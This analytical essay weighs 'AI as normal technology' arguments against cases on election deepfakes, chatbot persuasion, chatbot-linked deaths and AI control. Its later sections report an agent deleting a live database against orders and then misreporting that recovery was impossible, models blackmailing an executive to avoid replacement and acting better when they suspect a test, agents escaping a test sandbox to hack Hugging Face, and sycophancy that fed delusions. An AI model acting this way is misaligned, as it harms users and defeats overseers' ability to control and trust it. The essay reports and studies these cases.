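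Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to the demand for misinformation. They argue that people look for stories that fit what they already believe and don't much care how good the evidence is, so additional fakes mostly compete for the attention of the same partisans. In *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) agrees. He thinks people share political material to show which side they are on, and that its truth is secondary.

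The study has weaknesses. WIRED could list only the cases that somebody had noticed, and a similar list that the German Marshall Fund began in September 2023 had 133 cases. Narayanan and Kapoor, who had predicted the result, also decided which cases were deceptive and what the alternatives would have cost. More importantly, neither judgement measures the effect on voters, since even a fake that costs $200 could swing a close race. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that AI misinformation had much less impact than feared in every country that voted, but their main evidence is the lack of any known case where it had a large effect.

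### What did AI add to the Biden robocall?

The cost estimates are an example of marginal-risk reasoning, which counts only the harm AI adds beyond what was possible without it. For example, the total harm of the New Hampshire robocall in Joe Biden's cloned voice is whatever votes it suppressed, plus any damage to trust. The marginal harm is that total minus the harm the same person would have done without AI.

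Narayanan and Kapoor think the remainder is close to zero. The call was a fixed recording, so a human impersonator could have made it about as easily. The Federal Communications Commission has had rules against such calls for years, takes reports of them through tiplines, and fined the perpetrator $6 million. The trick also worked only on voters who believed the president was phoning them personally to tell them to stay home.

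This kind of reasoning is useful because it stops people from blaming AI for every lie someone tells with it. But its conclusion depends on what the forger would otherwise have done, which nobody can observe. A commenter on Schneier's post objected that money is only one measure of how easy something is. AI also saves time and work, and lets people without skills or contacts do the job. A human impersonator might have refused, or later talked to the police, so even if someone could have made the call without AI, they might not have.

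Cheap production also matters more when distribution is cheap. Suppose, with invented figures, that a forger pays $300 to make a fake and $9,700 to get it in front of voters. If AI makes production free, the forger saves 3 percent of the total cost, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that little has changed. If distribution costs only $100, because supporters pass the fake around in private messaging groups, the forger saves 75 percent.

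### Were the fakes rare, and why?

Other counts support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the fakes were rare. *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, from the civil society alliance CIVICUS, cites a count by the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body, that found 215 cases across all 50 countries with competitive national elections in 2024. That is about four per country, and no country had more than 30. CIVICUS calls all of them disinformation, but the panel evidently counted harmless uses too, since it judged 38 percent of the incidents related to national parties and candidates to be beneficial. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms. Government Technology reported similar findings from a 2024 Brookings Institution panel that included Narayanan: data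 from Community Notes, which let users add context to misleading posts, showed no "overwhelming flood" of generated content.

These counts have gaps like those in the incident databases, and Meta published few details. But even if the panel found only a tenth of the cases, the true figure would be about 43 per country, which is still not a flood. The pessimists were wrong about political deepfakes in 2024, and by the likelihood-ratio test, the flood theory should lose a good deal of credibility. Narayanan and Kapoor share the credit with Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, who also argued in 2023 that the fears were overblown.

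It's less clear that they were right about the reason. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections there. The Indian interviewees included influencers, political consultants and others who made political content with AI, and these creators mostly described being afraid of the law and of losing their reputations. One influencer had become more careful about facts after an arrest. The founder of an AI company began putting visible watermarks on his work after a deepfake of a Bollywood actress caused a national scandal. Many creators made their political images obviously artificial, which protected them legally and, in their view, persuaded people just as well. Indian fact-checkers saw less use of ElevenLabs' software for voice clones after the company introduced a fee of $1 a month, because paying tied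 users to an identifiable account.

Daepp and colleagues dispute an explanation they attribute to Narayanan and Kapoor, among others. They found that campaigns could get around the distribution bottleneck by hiring influencers, paying content farms or messaging voters directly. This only partly refutes the explanation, because people wouldn't pay for reach if it weren't scarce. But which explanation is right affects what to expect next. If weak demand and costly distribution keep political deepfakes rare, they should stay rare whatever governments do, but if the main reason is fear of prosecution, they could spread wherever enforcement is weak or the forger is anonymous or abroad.

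The fear explanation also fits two kinds of deepfake that did spread, sexual images and scam advertisements. The makers of "nudifying" tools work where the law is vague or unenforced, and scammers are already breaking the law. The distribution argument doesn't apply to either harm, because neither needs a mass audience. Narayanan and Kapoor left both out of their conclusion about elections, but in June 2023 they had written that existing defences against sexual deepfakes were inadequate and that real-time voice cloning gave scammers a new ability. In March they had suggested that the fear of scams might be overblown too, and the $25 million Arup fraud in January 2024 suggests they were right to change their view. Citing the 78 cases as evidence that fears about deepfakes in general were exaggerated is a misuse of the study.

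They also set aside the liar's dividend, the advantage a politician gains by dismissing a genuine recording as AI-generated. That exclusion is harder to defend in an essay about political misinformation. A few famous fakes may be enough to make the excuse believable, and counting fakes can't measure how often it works.

Lists of deepfakes also leave out AI-written text. In Taiwan, a mistranslated government alert reported a missile launch when a satellite was passing over. A burst of posts followed, with wording that AI had varied to make them look like the views of many people. An Indian influencer told Daepp and colleagues that varied wording helps to push a hashtag without fact-checkers noticing. Nobody knows how common this is, and posts that escape notice are unlikely to be counted.

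Two other things make it hard to draw lessons from 2024. Governments, platforms and fact-checkers prepared for deepfakes more than they ever had before, so the warnings may have helped prevent the predicted harm. There is also little evidence from later elections. CIVICUS found no comprehensive data for 2025 and says that news coverage had declined. The drop in reports of AI misinformation that year may therefore partly reflect editors' loss of interest, just as the Kosovo cluster in 2026 reflected Atherton's curiosity.

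### Persuasion by chatbot

In the LLaMA essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the biggest threat from language models was probably personalized conversation, which can persuade people better than one message sent to everyone. Even a perfect list of deepfakes would have left out such conversations.

By 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor were more confident. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argued that people are already close to the limit of what is possible in persuasion, because the rest is chance. They therefore predicted that AI wouldn't do much better than trained people at getting others to act against their own interests. They said some experiments wouldn't test this prediction, such as one on whether AI could get people to give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often do that anyway. They admitted that it was unclear how much allowance to make for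 minor human limitations such as impatience.

The largest relevant test is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities, which first appeared in June 2026. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted in writing with an AI system or a human who tried to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table gives the average shift compared with the control group.

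| Persuader | Experience and preparation | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 career conversations; issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Best tenth of an online persuasion tournament | Three hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research; a say in the choice of issues | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
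| AI | Instructions to provide information | about 13 |

The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Among people who began by opposing the policy, 48 percent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. This is some evidence against the demand theory, which says it is extremely hard to convince people of false claims they don't already agree with. It doesn't directly contradict the theory, since opposing a policy is a weaker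 commitment than belonging to a political camp.

In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person over the control group, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

Five to ten months later, among the people Hackenburg and colleagues could survey again, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders, and they found no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The median conversation had lasted 14 minutes, and a campaign would struggle to get that much attention from people who weren't being paid to take a survey. The distribution bottleneck therefore still holds for campaigns, but not for the companies that run popular chatbots, because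 hundreds of millions of people already talk to those chatbots every week, sometimes about politics.

These results don't refute the narrower prediction about self-interest. Changing an opinion in a survey requires no sacrifice, and donating up to a pound to charity is close to the kind of test that Narayanan and Kapoor had rejected a year earlier. They had also said that the prediction applied especially to comparisons with teams of people using simple software, and the human persuaders worked alone. But the experiments undermine the reasoning behind the prediction. If people were near the limit of persuasion, the AI could not have beaten coached champions by four points. Narayanan and Kapoor consider speed an important human limitation but irrelevant to most tasks, and in written argument it seems to account for nearly all of the gap. They could treat slow typing as a minor limitation and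 adjust for it, but an AI trying to persuade a voter or defraud someone would still have the advantage of speed.

Testing the prediction properly would require talking people into seriously harming themselves or their finances, which no ethics board should approve. Better evidence will have to come from people whom chatbots have already harmed.

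## How did the skeptics account for chatbot-linked deaths and delusions?

Gary Marcus predicted a chatbot-related death in August 2022, before ChatGPT existed. He wrote the prediction for WIRED, which published it that December in a list of forecasts for 2023. He later summarized it in *A few dark words about chatbots and death* as a warning that 2023 would bring the first such death, perhaps by suicide. He had also expected it would be hard to prove the chatbot was the cause.

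The first widely reported case came from Belgium in March 2023. A man whom the press called Pierre had killed himself after six weeks of intense conversation with a chatbot named Eliza. The chatbot ran on GPT-J, an open-source language model, though some headlines blamed ChatGPT. The conversations had turned mystical, and Pierre had raised the idea of sacrificing himself if Eliza would look after the planet. His widow was convinced that he would still be alive without the chatbot. Marcus was more cautious, writing that April that Pierre was clearly already vulnerable, that such deaths usually have several causes, and that nobody could be certain what part the chatbot had played. But he thought any competent professional would have recognized the danger in the final exchange and urged immediate care.

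A reader of the post asked how this differed from Goethe's 1774 novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, which allegedly set off a wave of suicides. Marcus had already partly answered this by saying that scale matters, as does the intimacy people develop with chatbots. Unlike a novel, a chatbot also responds to what the user has just written, so it can reinforce a dangerous idea. Goethe couldn't tell when a reader was in danger, but a developer can train a chatbot to respond to signs of crisis, and therefore has a responsibility that a novelist doesn't have.

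Marcus's prediction came true on schedule. It required only a public link between a chatbot and a death, which is a fairly low bar, but he deserves some credit for making it before hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots. His reasoning held up less well. In *Don't Go Breaking My Heart*, a post from early 2023, he summarized the prediction as the idea that the bigger language models are, the more likely someone is to get hurt. But GPT-J was small, with about 6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) compared with 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3, so the idea holds up better if "bigger" means more popular.

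In April 2023 he also thought misinformation, cybercrime and lost jobs would probably harm society more than bad psychological advice from chatbots would. The harm he feared from misinformation didn't materialize in the 2024 elections, while reports of deaths like Pierre's continued.

### What have the lawsuits settled?

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024 after months of talking with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. She alleged that it had failed to prevent a relationship that drew her son away from his family, and that its product didn't respond adequately when he wrote about harming himself. Character.AI, its two founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and four others, according to *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026). The terms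 were not available at the time. Because of the settlement, no jury will decide whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death.

Character.AI had already announced that it would stop letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that the company filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026 and that its chief executive blamed legal, regulatory and operational trouble.

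The case against OpenAI that drew the most attention concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. Citing his chat logs, his parents allege that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility. In a court filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, the company attributes the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT, by which it means use it did not permit or intend, not malicious use.

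In February 2026 a judge combined the Raines' suit with eleven others in one proceeding, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), and paused all twelve until a coordinating judge took over. OpenAI supported combining the cases, and the Raines opposed it. In August, with a verdict still far off, the coordinating judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

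New lawsuits are arriving faster than courts can resolve the old ones. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count eight from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs in one week of October 2026. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes three that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law filed that month. One concerns a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness who died by suicide. The other two concern people who say that months of conversation with ChatGPT made them psychotic.

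All of these remain allegations. The plaintiffs' lawyers choose which messages to quote, and a few lines from months of conversation can mislead in either direction. Even a verdict for the plaintiffs would establish only that ChatGPT was more likely than not a substantial factor in one person's death, not how often this happens.

### Why chatbots flatter people

The lawsuits mostly claim that ChatGPT agreed with users too much, not that it gave them wrong answers as it did Mata's lawyers. Researchers call this sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It comes largely from training. After a model learns to predict text, developers adjust it to produce answers that people rate highly, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. The plaintiffs in the San Francisco Superior Court proceeding add that ChatGPT remembers intimate details, imitates human empathy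 and is available at any hour, so it can replace friends who might disagree.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and users soon noticed it extravagantly praising bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, and afterwards explained that it had given too much weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and people in a small trial had liked it. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

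Adam Raine died two weeks before that update came out, so it could not have caused his death. The earlier versions of GPT-4o were also agreeable, and many users loved them for it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, attached users complained, so the company brought the old model back for paying customers. Marcus had noticed this kind of attachment in early 2023, when another chatbot company removed a popular feature for erotic role play. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT app on 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

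Whether sycophancy counts as misalignment depends on what OpenAI intended. If it wanted a helpful assistant and its training produced a sycophantic one instead, the sycophancy was misalignment. The plaintiffs think OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep people talking. If they are right, the sycophancy served OpenAI's purpose and was not misalignment.

"AI psychosis" is an informal name, not a diagnosis, for delusions or mania that develop or worsen during long conversations with a chatbot. Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter and one of the plaintiffs in San Francisco, told The New York Times that he spent about 300 hours over three weeks in conversations with ChatGPT that convinced him he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. He repeatedly asked it whether he was deluded, and it reassured him that he was not. He stopped believing in the theory after he described it to Google's Gemini and got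 a much more skeptical answer.

Experiments support one part of this account. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025), Moore, Grabb and colleagues compared the replies of several models, including GPT-4o, with the standards that medical institutions set for therapists. The models sometimes encouraged delusional thinking, which the researchers thought was probably due to sycophancy. The study is good evidence that chatbots give dangerous replies, but it doesn't establish how those replies affect people.

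Fang, Liu and colleagues, in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), studied the effect on people directly by assigning 981 adults to different ways of using ChatGPT for four weeks. The heaviest users ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. But participants decided for themselves how much to use it, so the study doesn't show whether heavy use made people lonely or lonely people used it more. Researchers also couldn't ethically assign anyone to a conversation they expected to cause psychosis.

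### More than a million people a week

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates the share of users who show signs of crisis in a given week. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts these shares into numbers of people, assuming roughly 800 million weekly users. The last two columns show how often GPT-5 responded as OpenAI wanted in deliberately difficult conversations, before and after an update to its August 2025 version.

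| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | August GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs, so adding them up would overcount. False alarms are a bigger problem. OpenAI compares its task to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If its software wrongly flagged only one in 2,000 unaffected users, it would raise about 400,000 false alarms a week, most of the 560,000 in the first row. But the software also misses people, and some users never reveal how they feel.

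More importantly, these are estimates of how many people in distress use ChatGPT, and most of them might be in distress without it. About 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year, according to the World Health Organization. At that rate, about 72,000 ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year, or nearly 1,400 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Some of them would have talked to it shortly before they died. A lawsuit can therefore describe a real death and a terrible conversation without showing that the conversation caused the death.

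The same arithmetic is little evidence that ChatGPT is safe. If ChatGPT raised the risk by 1 percent, about 720 more people would die each year across many countries, and national statistics probably wouldn't reveal that increase or a decrease of the same size. In 2023 Marcus expected many more incidents like the Belgian one, perhaps hundreds or thousands, and nobody can tell whether he was right.

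The test scores are OpenAI's own, and the clinicians it hired agreed with one another on only 71 to 77 percent of the responses they rated. Still, the scores suggest that a company can reduce the problem quickly once it tries. They also show that OpenAI started late, because the August version of GPT-5, released four months after Adam Raine's death, handled the hard conversations about psychosis and mania badly in nearly three quarters of cases. OpenAI did not add emotional reliance and psychiatric emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models until October.

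### What surprised Narayanan and Kapoor

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, and responded to these cases. They wrote that the spread of AI companions and some harms of sycophancy, such as AI psychosis, "have taken most observers by surprise". They added that the use of AI to manipulate elections, a harm many people had predicted, had not materialized.

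Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase "most observers" leaves it unclear whether they were surprised themselves. In a footnote, they point out that many people had discussed addiction and other mental health problems with chatbots, as they had in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*. Such warnings tended to rest on an analogy with social media. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that foreseeing some effect on mental health is different from predicting which effect, or how to avoid it.

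That seems an honest description of their record, but at least one observer had been more specific. In August 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots might fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis, because chatting with one feels so much like talking to a person even though the user knows it isn't one. He based this on what chatbots are like to use and what psychiatrists know about delusions. Marcus, a psychologist by training, had reasoned similarly. So an expert in the right field could foresee the type of harm, though not how common it would be.

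Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people can usually do this. They see product-building and adoption as a long causal chain between an improvement in AI's capabilities and its effect on society. Since that effect comes from complicated interactions between people and technology along the way, nobody can work it out from the technology alone. Cars and social media changed society in ways that hardly anyone expected.

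Their best example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project. In a 2021 essay, *What 2026 looks like*, he tried to predict the technology and its social effects. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions eerily accurate but say his social ones mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo acknowledged in a podcast. He is only one forecaster, but he is a good test because he got the technology right.

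The chatbot cases also fit their view of which risks matter most. They distinguish catastrophes from systemic risks, which are large harms that spread through society without any single disaster, such as entrenched discrimination, growing inequality or the loss of social trust. They argue that if AI is normal technology, systemic risks matter far more than catastrophic ones, because systemic risks arise when people and companies use AI to pursue their own interests. A company that makes its chatbot more agreeable because users prefer it that way is a good example. However, their long published list of systemic risks doesn't mention delusions or emotional dependence.

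They did revise their account of resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm. They had presented it as a way to deal with potential catastrophes, but in September 2025 they wrote that they should have been clearer that it also has an important role against more diffuse risks. If nobody can predict the next harm of this kind, governments will need to notice it early and react.

Ethan Zuckerman, who is sympathetic to Narayanan and Kapoor, attributes part of the unpredictability to the models themselves. In Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), he argues that the word "normal" makes AI sound as understandable as older machines. In more than 40 years of programming, he could trace a program's misbehavior to his own instructions. By contrast, for about a day in May 2025, Grok inserted claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about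 unrelated subjects. When the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci asked it why, it gave an explanation that might have been true or another invention. The sycophantic GPT-4o update supports Zuckerman's point, because the model's behavior surprised its developer before society had time to adapt to it.

### Would any harm have counted against them?

An unexpected wave of delusions seems to confirm a theory that AI's social effects will be unpredictable, but an expected wave would hardly have refuted it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that many readers find their thesis "almost tautological", and they call it a very weak claim. They answer that its core is the causal account, not a prediction of any particular harm. They also think it is worth stating because believers in imminent superintelligence reject it, expecting that a sufficiently capable AI could overcome the obstacles between capability and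 impact on its own.

This answer works only if the causal account is falsifiable, and parts of it are. If the account is right, harm should depend more on how companies design and release their products than on how capable the models are. People should also have real opportunities to intervene as harm develops, and enough time to do so.

The first of these holds up well. The April 2025 update made GPT-4o more flattering but not much smarter, and the Belgian case involved a model that was weak even for its time. OpenAI's later models were more capable and, at least in its own tests, safer in conversations about suicide, so someone tracking only capabilities would have missed the problem.

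People could also step in. OpenAI withdrew the update and retrained GPT-5, Character.AI restricted minors, and families and states went to court. But much of the repair came from training the models, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor want efforts to focus on deployment. They could reply that tuning a chatbot's manner is part of building a product, which they count separately from inventing new methods. That is reasonable, but it makes the boundary between development and deployment less useful for deciding where safety work should go.

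The skeptics' argument that people adopt AI slowly is weaker for chatbots, because a lonely person can start using one on a phone without the committees and trials that slow adoption in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that new capabilities now reach users almost instantly, but they note that almost a year after ChatGPT got its "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. That is a fair point about the economy, but it is less relevant to sycophancy. One percent of 800 million people is 8 million, and a harm that affects a few users in every 10,000 can be serious without widespread adoption.

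The difference between professional and personal use is clearest in medicine. In the September 2025 restatement, AI as Normal Technology argues that malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation keep most doctors from handing decisions to ChatGPT. These constraints don't apply to patients who ask ChatGPT directly, and OpenAI has said that more than 300 million people a week ask it about health and wellness. According to IBTimes UK, the parents of Bowen Wan, an Amazon engineer with epilepsy, allege in a lawsuit that GPT-4o guided her off her medication and advised her to hide this from her doctors. She died in February 2026. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a fake license number.

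Narayanan and Kapoor's account could still be right about hospitals, banks and government offices, where somebody has to approve a new system. The deaths and delusions are evidence that it doesn't apply to products people use privately. Narayanan and Kapoor could make their thesis easier to test by naming in advance the other uses of AI that bypass institutions, and predicting that harm will appear there first.

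## Does the claim that AI can be kept under control survive the cases where it was not?

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument against catastrophe is that people can keep AI under control even if it doesn't share human goals. The argument depends on somebody deciding how much access an AI system gets to databases, networks and machinery, whereas nobody has to approve a lonely person's use of a chatbot. In September 2025, AI as Normal Technology stated that control without alignment is possible, "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and requires no scientific breakthroughs. Alignment means giving a system the goals its developers intend. Control means limiting what the system can do whatever its goals are, for example by restricting its access, monitoring it and keeping the means to switch it off.

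### How the argument works

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, in its permissions, in the law and in the people who run it, so a system that improved its own design would still face them. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute therefore treats AI as a tool that people can keep controlling without drastic policies. It recommends methods such as audits, real-time monitoring and least privilege, a cybersecurity rule that a program should have access only to what it needs. They don't oppose alignment, but they don't want to rely on a model's own judgement about safety, because to judge well the model would need a great deal of personal information about its users, which would violate least privilege.

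Narayanan and Kapoor believe that unreliable systems will fail in minor work first, which gives organisations a reason to use methods of controlling AI. Their example is a robot that ignores traffic laws or steals because it was told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. A deceptive system could get past that stage by behaving well until it had power. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that developers already test for deception and that advances in AI will help to detect it.

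The argument also depends on their view that risks arise in deployment. If that is right, a failure in the laboratory does little harm, and people can learn from it.

The AI Futures Project agrees that control is useful while AI is close to human level. Its scenario includes a mediocre control system that helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. But it expects AI to become far more capable, and thinks ordinary security will fail when that happens. It illustrates this with a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, in which a good password stops every attacker except Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency, which nothing you do to your computer will stop.

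Ordinary cybersecurity assumes that defenders know which programs they can trust, that attackers have less money and skill than a government, and that no hacker can overthrow the legal system. A hostile superintelligence would violate all three assumptions. Spy agencies can't make the first two either, so they care about loyalty as well as keeping intruders out. The AI Futures Project thinks AI developers should do the same.

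This objection is about future systems. The AI Futures Project itself thinks good controls should work on the AI of 2025 and 2026, so a failure by a careless company wouldn't prove the objection right. Such a failure could still damage Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, which depends on companies both having controls available and applying them.

### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using other software as it goes. Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent, partly in capital letters, to change nothing without his permission. It deleted his live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then told him he couldn't recover the data, but the standard recovery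 function worked when he tried it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Within days the company began rolling out a change that automatically separated test databases from live ones, and it promised a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

Lemkin's instructions in capital letters worked only if the model obeyed them, while a separate test database protects the live data whatever the model does. The case therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for control. But Replit had sold the agent without this cheap, quick and decades-old fix, which fits badly with the idea that companies restrict an unreliable system until it proves itself. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly call Lemkin's project an early, low-stakes test that the agent failed, but Replit's paying customers were using the same product for their work.

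If Lemkin had believed the false message about recovery, he might have lost the data for good. Anyone who supervises an agent by asking it what it has done is relying on the system they are supposed to be checking.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

In May and June 2025, Anthropic published experiments on deception. In the best-known version, a model worked as an email assistant at a fictional company, with instructions to promote American competitiveness. It could learn from the emails that an executive, Kyle Johnson, planned to replace it that afternoon with a model that had different goals, and that the executive was having an affair. The researchers never told the model to use this information. They ran the scenario repeatedly with models from several companies and counted how often each threatened to expose the affair.

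Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each attempted blackmail in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. When the researchers removed both the planned replacement and the conflict over goals, the blackmail stopped. When they kept both and instructed the models not to use personal affairs as leverage, blackmail became less common but did not disappear.

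Critics complained that the scenario was contrived, and Anthropic largely agreed. Its researchers had placed the affair right beside the news of the replacement and left the model few other ways to protect its goal. They had seen no such blackmail in real use. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, compared research on AI scheming with the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which researchers read too much into striking anecdotes. The 96 percent rate comes from one carefully constructed scenario, so it can't be used to estimate how often an office assistant would blackmail anyone. The experiments do show that several companies' training had left the behavior possible.

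Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that testing revealed the blackmail problem before any real executive was harmed. But Anthropic began selling Claude Opus 4 the same day it published its first blackmail results. If the test was too artificial to be evidence of how the model would really behave, it can't have screened out a dangerous model, and if it was good evidence, Anthropic sold the model despite the results.

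In some of Anthropic's test runs, Claude Opus 4 wrote down whether it thought the situation was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it wrote that it was a test. The two sets of runs may have differed in other ways, and what a model writes about its reasoning can be inaccurate. Still, if models behave better when they recognise a test, passing early tests is weaker evidence that they will behave well at work, a problem engineers don't face when they inspect a bridge.

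### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest test of the control claim came in July 2026. OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack computer systems. The models were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and datasets. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, OpenAI identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed model it had not yet released.

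METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, later investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers in reducing AI risk, reports in *'Warning shots' for AI* that most of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July, for reasons nobody knows. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed only on 19 July, after agents in a separate test had gained administrator access to one of its own computing clusters.

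The known damage was small. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, published by Recorded Future, which sells security intelligence, reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets, apparently related to the exercises. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models or software. Recorded Future also notes that the methods were mostly familiar from human attacks. The attack was new because AI agents had apparently carried out all of it on their own.

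Several layers of protection were missing at the same time. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in public products. The test environment had a security flaw. The TIME journalist Harry Booth reported that OpenAI ran models under evaluation on a separate system that it did not monitor by default.

Layers of protection are valuable because their failure probabilities multiply, but only if the layers fail independently. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of three layers fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in 1,000. If one company neglects all three for the same reason, such as being in a hurry, the chance may be close to one in ten. Even at one in 1,000, the chance that at least one of 1,200 independent attempts gets through is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70 percent. Real agents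 that share what they have learned would probably succeed more often.

### Was anything rogue?

OpenAI's critics objected to the word "rogue" almost immediately. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, said the agent had done what OpenAI asked, by cheating. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written by technology optimists for Breakthrough Journal, likewise finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but adds that software doesn't need to be autonomous to do terrible damage.

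Woodward is right that the agents didn't rebel. OpenAI had told them to attack things, and Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that the agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them. But OpenAI didn't intend them to attack a real company, so this was still misalignment. The incident also closely resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of a robot that steals paperclips because its owner wants them quickly. They had chosen that example to show that such a system would never get far.

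Other critics thought the word understated OpenAI's responsibility. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a Bavarian media lab, told Straight Arrow in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the company was in effect blaming its model instead of admitting that it had botched an experiment. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that very basic engineering practices could have prevented the incident. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators who focus on the models' behavior rather than the managers' decisions risk giving OpenAI a defense.

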